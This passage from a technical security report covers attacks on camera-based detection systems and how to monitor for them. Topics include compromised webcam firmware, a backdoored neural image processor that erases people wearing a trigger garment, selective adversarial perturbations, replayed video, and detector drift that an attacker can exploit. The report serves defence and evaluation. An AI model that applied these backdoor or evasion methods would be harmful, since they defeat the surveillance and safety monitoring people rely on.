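Flare removal has to distinguish the streak from real lights. Flare7K++ left part of the streak in the picture, while MFDNet also removed headlamps and a nearby lamp, which made the vehicle harder to see. Both worked better by day, when 30% to 45% of the shift remained. Both were too slow for video at 30 frames per second. The depth model alone took 14.6 milliseconds per frame, but adding MFDNet raised the total to about 50 milliseconds, and adding Flare7K++ raised it to about 170.

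General image enhancement processes streaks and scene alike, so it may strengthen both. CLAHE reduced the shift in the table but raised the opposite shift from 32.4% to 37.8%, which makes vehicles seem closer. Retinexformer changed the estimated distance by 7.8% even in images without scratches.

Retraining failed to protect md4all because the attacker could adapt. After He and colleagues retrained the model on images with random simulated scratches, they searched for new scratches that would fool it. These made vehicles seem up to 33.5% closer at night, slightly more than before retraining. Retraining also increased the model's ordinary error at night from 13.9% to 19.8%, although it reduced the daytime error from 6.6% to 4.5%. Retraining might still help against accidental scratches, which aren't designed to fool the model.

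He and colleagues conclude that an effective defence probably has to inspect the optics themselves (a later section explains how). Fitting a new cover removes the scratches completely, so outdoor cameras should have covers that staff can replace on site.

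## Tampered firmware, image processing and camera links

Someone who controls a camera's software can change how it exposes and processes every frame, or send a different picture, without a lamp, a sticker or a line of sight. Inspecting the lens and its cover would not reveal the tampering. The yard's assessment rated this threat 4, one level below a smear on the dome.

### How attackers get into a camera

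*BadCam Now Weaponizing Linux Webcams*, an August 2025 report by the security company Eclypsium, describes a flaw in two Lenovo webcams, the 510 FHD and the Performance FHD. Both run Linux, and neither checked for a valid signature before accepting new firmware. An attacker could send someone an altered webcam, or take over a computer remotely and rewrite the firmware of the attached webcam. The altered webcam could then act as a keyboard and type commands while still working as a camera. Wiping the computer would not remove the malicious software, because it is stored in the webcam.

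Eclypsium demonstrated an attack on the computer but did not demonstrate false images. Altering the images should also be possible, because the flaw gives an attacker complete control of the camera's software.

The flaw's official severity score of 6.8 out of 10 may be too low, because it assumes the attacker has physical access, which Eclypsium's remote route doesn't require. Lenovo's description in the vulnerability record, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4371* (2025), makes the same assumption. SecurityWeek's *BadCam* adds that attackers had already exploited a separate Linux flaw that could give them control of the computer. The record listed no known attacks on the webcams. Eclypsium reported the problem in March 2025, and Lenovo released a fix, version 4.8.0, in August.

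An attacker can compromise a networked camera without first compromising a computer beside it. *LG Innotek Camera Multiple Models* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers two security cameras, the LND7210 and LNV7210R. An attacker could bypass the login over the network and gain administrative access, and CISA rated the attack as low in complexity. It listed all versions as affected, so owners had no safe version to install at the time.

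### Changing the camera's settings

An administrator can usually change many of the settings below, and altered firmware can change all of them. The effects in the table follow from how cameras work, but most have not been tested directly.

| Change | What the model receives | What a person watching notices |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit on exposure or gain | Dark frames in which people barely stand out at night | A dark picture that looks like a failed lamp |
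| Much longer exposure | Blurred people and vehicles | Little until something moves |
| Altered colour table | Wrong colours, such as a red signal that looks green | A tint, or very little if only one hue changes |
| Altered tone table | Dark areas without detail | Slightly deeper shadows |
| Stronger noise reduction in the ISP | Distant people with faint or missing outlines | A cleaner picture |
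| Delayed or mistimed frames | Sharp images with the wrong timing | Jerky motion, or nothing if the delay is constant |

If a person crosses the yard at 1.4 metres per second and each metre covers 50 pixels, a 40-millisecond exposure smears their image over about 3 pixels. A 200-millisecond exposure smears it over 14, more than half the width of the body. Auto-exposure would lower the gain to compensate, so the empty yard would look as bright as before and less noisy. But the camera could then deliver at most five frames per second, which a monitor can easily check.

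A tone table converts each input brightness level into an output level. Suppose the ground in an unlit corner has a level of 12 and an intruder's coat has a level of 20. A normal table might raise these to 30 and 46. An altered table that converts every level below 24 to 30 would give the coat and the ground the same brightness, without affecting the brighter parts of the picture.

Moderate changes to colour, tone and noise reduction are unlikely to hide people from a detector. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied four combinations of such settings to test images. The detector still found the people in their examples, with little change in confidence. An attacker who tuned the settings against a particular detector might do better, since these were not chosen to hide people.

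Timing changes can cause software errors without altering any pixels. If images arrive 200 milliseconds late, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour is 2.8 metres further along the road than its newest image shows. If the camera captures 20 frames per second but reports 30, objects move 1.5 times as far between frames as they would at the reported rate, so the software's speed estimates are 50% too high.

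### A garment that makes the ISP erase its wearer

Some newer security cameras use a neural network for part or all of the ISP, because it can remove noise and haze better than traditional methods. *Neural Invisibility Cloak* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a network can contain a backdoor. When someone wears a garment with a particular repeated pattern, the network removes the person from the image and fills the gap with invented background.

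The main threat is a supplier who trains the network for the camera's maker. The supplier doesn't have to change the network's structure or the program that runs it, so processing takes no longer than before. The researchers also considered a weaker attacker, who can alter up to 10% of the training images but can't control the training.

An ISP network normally learns from pairs of noisy and clean images. Zhu and colleagues added photographs of the garment to some noisy images but not to the matching clean ones. The network therefore learned to replace the garment's pattern with something that fits the surroundings. Each small piece of the pattern looks much like the next, so the network can recognise it despite folds, distance or body shape.

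The first versions left a blurred patch where the person had been. The researchers then added a second network during training to judge whether the filled area looked real, and this made the invented background sharper.

#### Normal image quality

The researchers tested U-Net, a network built from local image filters, and Restormer, a transformer that can relate distant parts of an image. They trained each design for four tasks: removing noise, removing rain, removing haze, and converting raw sensor data into a finished image.

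The backdoor had little effect on ordinary images. Across the eight networks, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how closely an image matches a clean reference, fell from 28.8 to 28.2 decibels. The Restormer networks with the backdoor averaged 29.1 decibels and the U-Net networks without it averaged about 28.2, so a buyer comparing the two on image quality alone would have chosen the compromised Restormer.

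#### Tests with a real garment

For the physical test, a person wearing the garment walked through the camera's view. The researchers used two video clips with 960 frames in total, filmed against backgrounds that the networks had not seen in training. YOLO11X, a recent object detector, found the person in 95.0% of frames without the attack. The table shows how often it still did so after the compromised network had processed them:

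| Network | Without the second network in training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Restormer | 1.7% | 0.0% |

Frames from the same clip resemble one another, so 960 frames from two clips are weaker evidence than 960 separate scenes. This test also covered only noise removal.

People did only slightly better than the detector. Zhu and colleagues asked 89 volunteers to pick out the images that contained a person. The volunteers found the person in the garment in 91.5% of unaltered images, but in only 26.8% of attacked ones. When told that ten more images each contained a hidden person, over 80% said finding the person took at least some effort. These were still images, and a guard watching video might notice a slight shimmer moving across the yard.

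The garment has to cover most of the body. The networks replaced more than 96% of the garment's pixels on average, but traces remained when its inside was visible or when an obstacle hid everything except part of a leg. Shadows and reflections also remained visible in the image.

The attacker with access only to training images also had some success. When 5% or 10% of the images were altered, the networks filled the gap convincingly enough to reduce detections considerably. When only 1% or 2% were altered, the networks still recognised the pattern but filled the area less well.

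#### A small patch that removes a stop sign

A variant of the attack removes a whole object from the image when a small coloured square is attached to it. The researchers trained networks to remove stop signs, using squares that covered between 0.6% and 10% of the sign. Signs without a square stayed in the image.

They then printed 20 pictures of stop signs on paper and placed a printed square on or beside each one:

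| Position of the square | Sign fully removed | Partly removed | Not removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 17 of 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Corner | 14 of 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Outside the sign | 9 of 20 | 3 | 8 |

The backdoor also worked when the square was away from the centre, although it had appeared only at the centre during training. In digital tests, the patch was less effective than the garment at preventing detection, probably because stop signs vary more than one particular garment does. None of these tests involved a moving car, which would have to keep failing to detect the sign as it approached for the attack to succeed.

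### Why checks for blank or frozen video miss the backdoor

Many video systems raise an alarm if the picture goes black, loses contrast or stops changing. The backdoor causes none of these faults. The clock keeps running, leaves move in the wind, and everything outside the garment comes from the live scene.

The altered area is also small. A person 85 pixels tall and 25 wide fills about 0.1% of a 1920 × 1080 frame. If the network changes each of those pixels by 50 levels, the frame's average brightness changes by only 0.05 levels, far less than a passing cloud would change it.

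Software designed to find edited images did not solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues tried IID-Net, which looks for areas that another program has filled in, and it did no better than guessing. ManTraNet, which looks for many kinds of forgery, scored 0.88 on images from U-Net and 0.70 on those from Restormer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that scores 0.70 would raise far too many false alarms on continuous video.

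### Finding or removing the backdoor

A developer who has access to the ISP network can look for the backdoor directly. Zhu and colleagues ran a computer search for any patch that the network would replace with background. The search needed only about 100 images and was far more successful on compromised networks than on clean ones. For the garment attack, the patterns it recovered resembled the real fabric.

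The search was less reliable against the patch variant in Restormer. It failed to recover the patch from one network, and with another it progressed abruptly rather than gradually. A developer who stops the search too early may therefore approve a compromised network.

Whether the backdoor could be removed also depended on the network's design. In U-Net, further training on about 1,000 clean images gradually weakened it, and disabling 90% of one layer before that training removed it with little loss of quality. Neither method worked on Restormer.

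The camera's owner usually receives only the finished images. The researchers suggest looking for shadows and reflections without a person to cause them, but did not build such a detector. They also suggest overlaying the raw input on the output, which would partly reveal the hidden person. The overlay makes the picture worse, and an attacker who expects it could train the network to compensate.

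Owners who can obtain raw frames can also convert a few of them with a conventional ISP, then run the person detector on both the converted frames and the camera's normal output. If the detector finds someone in only one version, staff should inspect both. This comparison works only if the attacker cannot also alter the raw frames.

### Why a pattern can fool one ISP and spare another

Even an image signal processor (ISP) without a backdoor can affect whether an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack adds a fine pattern of strength 4 to the raw image, and the classifier makes a mistake if the pattern's strength exceeds 5 in the processed image. An ISP that sharpens the image and doubles the pattern's strength to 8 would cause a mistake, while one that removes noise and reduces it to 1 would let the same classifier answer correctly.

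Phan and colleagues exploited such differences in a selective attack, which fools a classifier behind only one ISP. They didn't need to know how the commercial ISPs worked, because they trained a neural network to imitate each one and computed the disturbances on the imitations. The table compares the selective attack with an ordinary attack that ignores the other ISPs, using two hardware ISPs. The last two columns give the share of images that the classifier also got wrong behind the other hardware ISP.

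| Target | Success on the target | Error behind the other ISP, ordinary attack | Error behind the other ISP, selective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 92.2% | 28.4% | 4.3% |
| ARM Mali C71 | 93.8% | 34.3% | 4.8% |

The selective attack caused no errors when the images came from two simpler ISPs that ran in software. The classifier had received further training on images from these ISPs because their colour settings differ.

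In these tests, the researchers photographed pictures on a monitor and added the disturbance directly to the raw images. A real attacker would therefore need access between the sensor and the ISP. The version aimed at a particular lens was closer to a physical attack, because the monitor displayed the altered picture and the camera captured it through the lens.

A manufacturer could process some raw frames with a second ISP and compare the classifier's outputs. A selective attack would usually make them differ. But an attacker who knew about the second ISP could design a disturbance that works on both, and even attacks designed for one ISP worked on the other about three times in ten.

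The camera can also be the trigger. In *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to give a chosen wrong answer for pictures from one particular phone. The classifier recognised these pictures by subtle traces of the phone's hardware and processing.

### When the camera weakens an attack

Printed patterns that hide people from a detector often fail when the camera changes. Wei and colleagues photographed a person carrying such patterns with six cameras and ran YOLOv5 on the images. AdvPatch is a well-known pattern from 2019, while the researchers designed the new one to work across different ISP settings. The table shows how often each hid the person:

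| Camera | AdvPatch | New pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sony | 20% | 95% |
| Canon | 35% | 95% |
| iPhone | 0% | 100% |
| Redmi | 10% | 90% |
| Huawei | 20% | 100% |
| Samsung | 20% | 95% |

Each percentage comes from 20 photographs, so a difference of 5 points is one photograph. The ISP may explain only part of the variation, because the cameras also had different lenses and sensors.

An ISP can weaken an attack pattern that was designed without it, but a defender cannot assume that it will. In digital tests by Wei and colleagues, AdvPatch hid 19.7% of people in the original images and between 22.9% and 38.3% after processing with four ISP settings, so all four settings made the attack stronger. Wei and colleagues conclude that ISPs inherently weaken attacks, but these results do not support that as a general rule.

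Retraining the detector on images with the new pattern was a much better defence. The pattern had succeeded 95.8% of the time in the physical tests, but it no longer fooled the retrained detector. Average precision on images without an attack fell only from 85.0% to 84.6%. Compressing the images barely helped, and software that finds and removes patches made no difference in the physical tests. The researchers did not report testing a new pattern designed against the retrained detector.

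### Replayed and injected frames

An attacker who controls the firmware or the video link can replace live frames with recorded ones. If the recording shows an empty yard, the model correctly reports that nobody is in the picture. A guard sees the same empty yard and may notice only that the clock, weather or shadows are wrong. The attacker could also replace only part of the picture, such as the area around a gate, and leave the rest live.

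A simple check for frozen video tests whether each frame is identical to the one before it. In live video, random noise makes neighbouring frames differ even when nothing moves. A recording contains the same kind of noise, so it passes the check. If a ten-minute recording plays in a loop at 25 frames per second, each frame repeats exactly after 15,000 frames, and a monitor that stores a short fingerprint of each frame could detect the repeats. But the attacker can avoid exact copies by adding new noise or compressing the video again.

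Encrypting the link makes replacement harder only if the camera's private key stays secret. According to GCVE's *Milesight Cameras Use of Hard-coded Cryptographic Key* (2026), some firmware versions of Milesight's networked cameras used certificates with default private keys. Someone who obtained such a key could pose as a camera that uses it and send false video. The record lists 82 products and a severity of 9.8 out of 10, with no known attacks when it appeared in April 2026. (A later section explains how signed firmware and authenticated frames protect against replacement.)

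### Electromagnetic and acoustic interference

Some attacks disturb the camera's electronics from outside, without changing its software or the light that reaches it. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues explain in *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2026) that wires and circuit tracks can act as unintended antennas. Radio-frequency signals can therefore alter the sensor's electrical signal before the camera converts it into numbers, or disturb the cable that carries the image. The model may then receive images with bands, false colours or damaged frames. A person viewing the images would probably notice a strong disturbance.

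Researchers have used this method to alter images from CCD sensors, an older type than CMOS. The attacks in the review worked from no more than a metre away, needed equipment costing over $5,000 and required knowing which frequencies the camera responds to. An attacker could tamper with the yard camera much more easily using a ladder and a sticker.

Sound can disrupt the image from a camera with image stabilisation. The stabiliser relies on motion sensors with tiny moving parts, which vibrate strongly at certain frequencies. Sound at one of these frequencies makes the sensor register movement that isn't happening, and when the stabiliser corrects for it, the image blurs or shakes even though the camera is still. A fixed camera without stabilisation does not have this weakness. The longest range of any sound attack in the review, including those on other devices with similar sensors, was 7.7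 metres.

Shielding and better filtering reduce electromagnetic interference. A second camera helps against a signal aimed through the air at the first, but may not help against one that travels along a power cable, because that signal can reach every camera on the same supply. If the yard has two cameras, they should therefore have separate, filtered power supplies.

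## Setting a baseline for exposure and image statistics

When auto-exposure hides a disturbance from the picture, the camera's exposure time and gain can still reveal it. But the monitor can recognize abnormal values only by comparing them with a baseline, a record of that camera's normal readings at that time of day.

### What to log

These readings respond to most of the attacks on light and optics described so far:

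| Reading | How to obtain it | What an unusual value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure time | From the camera | Added light if shorter, a film or cover if longer |
| Gain | From the camera | As for exposure time |
| Mean level | Average of all pixels | A sudden cover, or exposure at its limit |
| Saturated fraction | Share of pixels at the maximum level | A lamp or laser aimed at the camera |
| Local gradient | Average difference between neighbouring pixels | Blur, dirt or a cover |
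| Colour balance | Red ÷ green and blue ÷ green, before white balance | Coloured film or infrared light |
| Day-night state | From the camera | Interference with the infrared-cut filter |

The day-night state also explains many harmless jumps in the other readings.

libcamera, open-source camera software for Linux, defines per-frame values for exposure time, for the gain applied in the sensor and in later processing, and for the red and blue correction factors. It also has a value that shows whether auto-exposure has settled. Readings taken while the loop is still adjusting are best kept out of the baseline. Many finished security cameras provide fewer values, so a buyer should ask for the list.

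One summary per minute is enough for the long-term record. It should contain the minimum and maximum as well as the median, because the median alone would not show a light that flashes for a few seconds. The monitor should calculate the image statistics outside the camera. The exposure values have to come from the camera, so altered firmware could report false ones.

### Estimating the light from the exposure log

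Rearranging the exposure relation from the first section gives the luminance of the scene:

luminance = recorded level × (f-number)² ÷ (*k* × exposure time × gain)

The operator rarely knows the constant *k*, but it cancels out when comparing a frame with a reference frame from the same camera. If the lens has a fixed opening, the f-number cancels too:

light ÷ reference light = (level ÷ reference level) × (reference exposure time ÷ exposure time) × (reference gain ÷ gain)

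libcamera's code multiplies the same ratios, with a separate ratio for each kind of gain. Its example reference is a frame taken at 1,000 lux with an exposure of 10 milliseconds and a gain of 4. An equally bright frame taken at 20 milliseconds and a gain of 8 therefore indicates 1,000 × ½ × ½ = 250 lux.

*Estimating Solar Irradiance Using Sky Imagers* (Dev, Savoy and colleagues, 2019) applied this relation to cameras pointed at the sky over Singapore and compared the results with a solar sensor. Most readings followed a straight line, but the brightest departed from it. A monitor should treat the estimate as unreliable when many pixels are saturated, because the recorded level is then too low.

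The researchers also had to undo gamma correction, the brightness curve that cameras apply to finished images. They divided each pixel level by the maximum and raised the result to the power of 2.2. In a gamma-corrected image, a drop in level from 120 to 60 means the light has fallen to 22% of its earlier value, not 50%. HDR merging and tone mapping that varies across the frame are much harder to undo, so raw frames give a better estimate when the camera provides them.

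The result describes the light that reaches the sensor rather than the light in the yard. It also depends on what is in view, so snow or a parked white lorry raises it.

### A film that halves the light

Suppose someone sticks an even grey film over the dome of the yard camera, and the film passes half the light. The table uses the constants from the underpass example (an f-number of 2, a *k* of 0.24 and a target level of 120):

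| Moment | Exposure time | Gain | Recorded level | Estimated luminance (cd/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 ms | 1 | 120 | 400 |
| First frame with the film | 5 ms | 1 | 60 | 200 |
| After auto-exposure has adjusted | 10 ms | 1 | 120 | 200 |

Photographers call a doubling or halving of exposure one stop. *Personalized Exposure Control Using Adaptive Metering and Reinforcement Learning* (2018) expresses exposure on the same scale, as the base-2 logarithm of exposure time multiplied by ISO speed (a measure of gain). Increasing the exposure time from 5 to 10 milliseconds at a fixed ISO speed raises this value by 1.

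After the adjustment, the guard sees a normal picture and the mean level is back on target, so the change appears only in the exposure log. The film does little harm by day, but at night it adds blur or noise, and the picture gets darker once exposure time and gain reach their limits.

A passing cloud can also halve the light, so one low estimate does not prove tampering. A second camera or a light sensor helps tell them apart, because a cloud affects both devices while the film affects only one. If the estimates from two yard cameras normally stay within 0.3 stops of each other, a difference of a full stop can trigger an alarm within minutes.

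Without a second device, the monitor has to rely on the camera's own history, which takes longer. Suppose the weather makes the noon estimate vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.2 stops. The average over *n* days then has a standard deviation of 1.2 ÷ √*n*, so a one-stop shift exceeds three standard deviations only after 13 days. Weather tends to persist, so the real delay would be longer. If the yard's lamps provide most of the light at night, the monitor may detect the film sooner from night readings, because the lamps vary less than daylight.

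The scene in front of the car's camera keeps changing, so past readings from the same time of day make a poor baseline. The car's software can instead compare the estimate with one from another forward-facing camera, or with the reading from the light sensor that switches on the headlamps.

### How long to record, and how to divide the record

Staff should clean and inspect the camera before recording starts, because any fault already present becomes part of what the monitor treats as normal.

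Research offers little guidance on how long to record. For *Poster*, a short paper on outdoor cameras, Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster (2026) collected images over ten days. For *A Survey of Feature Types and Their Contributions for Camera Tampering Detection*, Mantini and Shah (2023) analysed 24 hours from one camera. Neither period includes a change of season. A reasonable plan for the yard is to use wide provisional limits for the first four weeks, set proper limits from that record, and revise them as the first year's readings come in.

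Mantini and Shah fitted a separate model to each hour because the light and the scene varied greatly during the day. Over a year, clock time is a poor guide to lighting. In London the sun rises more than four hours earlier in June than in December, so 6 a.m. readings are taken in full daylight in June and in darkness in December. Grouping readings by the sun's height above the horizon avoids this problem. Morning and afternoon need separate groups if shadows fall differently. The camera's day and night modes also need separate groups.

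Very fine groups contain too few examples. The operator should count how many different days a group contains, because readings from the same day can be nearly identical. Four weeks of one-minute summaries give 1,680 readings for each hour of the day, but these cover only 28 days, and a single foggy morning can account for 60 of them.

A new lens, a firmware update, a change of view or new yard lighting requires a new baseline. The old one is worth keeping because investigators may need it to work out when a change began.

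### Setting the thresholds

A threshold should be based on how much normal readings vary. Attarha and colleagues set theirs by measuring how much untampered images of the same place can differ.

The operator can then estimate how many false alarms to expect. If the normal range for a reading contains 99.9% of one-minute summaries, about 1.4 of each day's 1,440 summaries will fall outside it. Six numerical readings could produce more than eight false alarms a day.

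Many false alarms can be avoided by reporting a change only after it has lasted for some time. The manual for Image Health Analytics, a monitoring program from the camera maker Axis, suggests waiting 120 seconds before reporting a blocked view at an example site where delivery lorries stop in front of the camera. But an intruder can cross a yard in less than two minutes, so one delay cannot suit every alarm. The system could report severe changes, such as half the picture becoming saturated, within seconds, and create a maintenance task for mild changes only after they have lasted an hour.

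Combining exposure and saturation readings also helps identify the cause of a change. A lamp shining into the lens shortens the exposure and increases the fraction of saturated pixels, while a film on the lens lengthens the exposure and barely changes that fraction.

The Axis manual lists harmless causes of alarms, including raindrops, spider webs lit by infrared lamps, and headlamps that make a camera switch from night mode to day mode. It also warns that a blank wall, a field of grass or a dark room has too little detail for the program to report blocked, blurred or redirected views, although it still reports underexposure. If the yard is mostly bare concrete, a few high-contrast markings in view would give the program detail to measure.

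### Covered, defocused and moved cameras

Most research on camera tampering divides it into three categories, which Mantini and Shah define by their effect on the picture. A covered camera has its view blocked, for example by a hand or accumulated dust. A defocused camera produces a blurred picture, sometimes only because autofocus failed when the camera switched between day and night. A moved camera points in a new direction, and strong wind can also cause this.

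An even grey film, altered colours and replaced video fit none of these three categories, so a product with excellent scores in every category may miss such tampering completely.

Early detectors used hand-made rules. Hagui, Mahjoub and Boukhris (2016), in *Comparative study and enhancement of Camera Tampering Detection algorithms*, describe one that reports a covered camera when the variety of brightness levels drops sharply. Another reports defocus when fine detail falls below 70% of its starting value. Their combined method had a detection rate of 97.2%, but it was tested on only 41 video clips.

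Larger tests gave much worse results. The University of Houston's *UHCTD*, a public dataset, contains more than 26 gigabytes of images from two outdoor cameras. The images come from real surveillance footage, with covers, blur and changes of view added by image processing. This makes the labels exact, but a cover added after recording cannot affect auto-exposure as a real one would, so the dataset cannot be used to test an exposure log.

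Mantini and Shah tried ten simple statistics on a day of this footage, with over 250,000 frames. For each statistic, they chose the threshold with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The table shows one of the more selective statistics for each category:

| Tampering | Statistic | Tampered frames detected | Normal frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Variety of brightness levels, compared with the background | 37% | 8% |
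| Defocused | Total strength of edges | 47% | 21% |
| Moved | Difference between an earlier and a later background | 25% | 20% |

At three frames per second, even the 8% false-positive rate means a false flag about every four seconds. The statistic for detecting moved cameras was barely better than guessing. Mantini and Shah used a constant threshold for the whole day and say that an adaptive one could do better.

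### How a clean-reference detector works

Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, combine the mean level and the local gradient in a detector that learns only from frames that raised no alarm. It processes each frame in this order:

1. It calculates the mean and the gradient from a sample of the pixels, and records brightness on a coarse grid of 32 × 32 points.
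2. At start-up it collects 12 frames, leaving out any that are almost black. Their average mean and gradient become the reference.
3. It checks for a sudden change of scene, which requires the mean to jump by more than 80 levels between frames while the picture loses some of its gradient.
4. If it finds none, it applies the cover rule described below.
5. It rejects a suspected cover if the grid suggests that only the lighting has changed.
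6. It compares the mean with the reference and with the last clean frame, and reports a scene change if the difference exceeds both 80 levels and 80%.
7. It sends one alarm per episode. It adds the frame to the reference, replacing the oldest, only if no rule has fired.

A switch between day and night mode suppresses alarms about scene changes but not alarms about covers.

The cover rule has three conditions, and a frame must meet all of them:

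- the gradient is below 0.45 times the reference gradient
- the mean differs from the reference mean by more than 20 levels but no more than 45
- the mean is between 60 and 120

Suppose the reference has a mean of 100 and a gradient of 12, so the limit for the gradient is 5.4:

| Frame | Mean | Gradient | Change in mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cover | 70 | 4 | 30 | Meets the cover rule |
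| Defocused lens | 99 | 4 | 1 | Missed, because the mean has hardly changed |
| Black cover | 5 | 1 | 95 | Fails the cover rule, but step 6 reports it |

The defocused frame has lost as much detail as the covered one, but its mean brightness stays almost the same because blur spreads light without removing much of it.

These settings can also miss a covered lens in dark scenes. If the reference mean is 80 or less, a completely black cover cannot change it by more than 80 levels, and a black frame is outside the 60–120 range, so no rule fires. The yard camera may well produce pictures this dark at night. The detector checks for nearly black frames only at start-up, so a separate alarm for them during operation would catch this case.

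Noise can also defeat the gradient condition. On a featureless surface, random noise with a standard deviation of σ makes neighbouring pixels differ by about 1.13σ on average. Noise of 4 levels therefore gives a gradient of 4.5 even if the cover hides everything. With a night-time reference gradient of 8, the limit would be 3.6, and the covered frame would pass as clean. The simulated covers in the experiments had noise of only 1.2 levels.

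### What the detector found, and what it missed

Ma and colleagues first tested the detector on short sequences made from eight background videos. Of these sequences, 320 fell within the detector's declared scope. Half contained a simulated cover or a sudden change of scene, and the other half were unaltered or had a sudden change in lighting. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of events that the detector found.

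| Method | F1 | Covers detected | Scene changes detected | False alarms, per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-reference detector | 0.800 | 94% | 49% | 7% |
| Brightness histogram | 0.777 | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Gradient alone | 0.756 | 96% | 31% | 5% |

The new detector's F1 was 0.023 higher than the histogram method's, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference, from −0.041 to 0.085, includes zero, so it is unclear which method has the higher F1. The new detector classified significantly more sequences correctly, mainly because it raised far fewer false alarms. For covers alone, the simple gradient test did about as well.

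The 94% also reflects how the researchers made the covers, which changed the mean by 24 to 40 levels, well inside the range the rule accepts. When they varied the change from 5 to 80 levels on other videos, detection peaked inside the accepted range and declined above it.

UHCTD shows how seldom its tampering fits that range. Ma and colleagues sorted its 576 events by whether they met the detector's declared conditions:

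| Events | Detected | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Covers within scope | 6 of 9 | 0.667 |
| All events within scope | 9 of 22 | 0.409 |
| Loss of gradient without the required change in mean | 9 of 172 | 0.052 |
| All other events, outside the scope | 6 of 382 | 0.016 |

The detector's recall, the share of events it found, was 0.667. This is based on nine events and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.93. The detector found eight of the 192 covers in the dataset.

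The detector also flagged a larger share of the normal frames (4% to 5%) than of the tampered ones (2% to 3%). It raised no false alarms on about nine hours of other public video, though a later section explains how little this proves. It may be useful for detecting one kind of cover, but a yard that relied on it alone would miss most tampering.

Its log is more broadly useful because it can store the mean, the gradient, both reference values and whether a rule suppressed the alarm for each frame. A reviewer can then see which condition caused a false alarm or a missed cover.

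### How a reference drifts

Many detectors build their reference from recent frames so that it adjusts to changing daylight. Mantini and Shah warn that if tampered frames enter the reference, the detector stops flagging the tampering and may flag normal frames once the tampering ends.

With a window of 12 frames, this happens almost at once. The grey cover in the example has a mean of 70 and a gradient of 4. If every frame entered the reference, each covered frame would lower the reference mean by 2.5 levels. After four covered frames, the reference mean would be 90, only 20 levels above the covered picture, and the cover rule would no longer apply. At 25 frames per second, the alarm would last 0.16 seconds.

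A detector can prevent this by not learning from frames while its alarm is on. In a test with long-lasting covers, Ma and colleagues' detector kept its alarm on in every sequence, while the alarm turned off in all of them when a version learned from every frame. However, a permanent but harmless change, such as a new wall, can keep the alarm on until someone accepts the new view.

According to the Axis manual, the commercial product Image Health Analytics relearns the scene if the view is blocked or redirected for more than 10 minutes. It sends an alarm first, then treats the changed view as normal. The guard's software should therefore keep the alarm active until someone has looked at the camera. Restarting Image Health Analytics also makes it relearn the scene, so staff should check the view first.

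"Clean" only means that the frame triggered no rule. The defocused frame in the earlier example triggers none, so it enters the reference, and after 12 such frames the reference gradient is 4. The limit for detecting a cover then falls from 5.4 to 1.8, so the grey cover, with a gradient of 4, would also pass. An attacker can make a cover harder to detect by blurring the lens first.

Slow soiling causes the same kind of drift. If dirt reduces the gradient by 1% a day, each frame looks almost identical to the 12 before it, so the detector never reacts, even after 80 days, when the picture has lost more than half its gradient. A fixed baseline from commissioning would show a 25% loss after 29 days.

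The yard needs both a sliding and a fixed reference. The sliding reference detects sudden changes despite the changing daylight. The fixed reference contains typical values for each group of hours and seasons, and changes only when a named person approves a new version after inspecting the camera. Comparing recent weekly medians with the fixed reference reveals slow losses of image quality. This comparison cannot distinguish dirt from a faulty focus motor, so the next section describes more specific measurements.

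In *Camera Tampering Detection using Generative Reference Model and Deep Learned Features* (2019), Mantini and Shah trained a neural network on normal images from a camera and used it to generate reference images that don't depend on recent frames. This prevents the reference from drifting during use, but the network still has to be trained on images from a period when nobody tampered with the camera.

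### Do learned detectors work better?

A classifier trained to detect tampering on one camera may not work on another. Ma and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, on two days of UHCTD footage from one camera. On two later days from the same camera, it detected 89% of tampered frames and flagged 4.9% of normal ones. On the other camera, no threshold that kept false alarms to 5% of frames detected any tampering.

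Attarha and colleagues found a similar trade-off between accuracy and effort. They compared a neural network with a set of rules on 1,200 still images, half of them blurred, rotated or blocked:

| | Rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 99.75% |
| Images needed to set it up | 8 normal | 1,200 normal and 1,200 tampered |
| Size | 8.77 KB | 37.8 MB |

The program matches distinctive points in a new image against those in eight normal images taken at different times of day and in different weather. Too few matches mean the view is blurred or blocked. With enough matches, the program estimates how far the camera has rotated and reports any rotation above 50 degrees. A smaller rotation can pass as normal, even if it takes the gate out of view.

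Based on the published precision and recall, the rules flagged about 58 of the 600 normal images, and the network flagged only one. But the network's training and test images apparently came from the same ten days, so it may do worse in another season. If someone repositions the camera, the network needs a new set of normal and tampered images.

Matching distinctive points is still a sensible way to detect a moved camera, because the mean and gradient often hardly change when the view shifts. Ma and colleagues' detector raised an alarm in only 3 of 80 sequences with a shifted view. In a small trial, a simple point-matching test detected all six moved views but also flagged three of six normal clips, so it needs careful calibration.

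Simple thresholds also transfer poorly between cameras. When Ma and colleagues chose thresholds on one UHCTD camera and applied them to the other, some flagged too little and others raised too many false alarms. Their cover rule did keep false alarms low on Attarha and colleagues' images, flagging fewer than 1% of normal pictures without any adjustment, but it found only 20% to 39% of the blocked ones. A supplier's accuracy figure from other sites is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at the yard, and the operator should ask for a trial on the yard's own camera, with staff covering, blurring and turning it.

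## Monitoring the condition of the lens

A monitor that averages sharpness over the whole frame can miss a small mark on the lens. If dirt halves the sharpness in 5% of an evenly detailed picture, the average falls by only 2.5%. Ma and colleagues accordingly don't claim that their detector will find subtle partial covers. To catch such marks, a monitor has to check parts of the picture separately and determine whether each mark is on the optics or in the scene.

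### Telling a mark from an object in the scene

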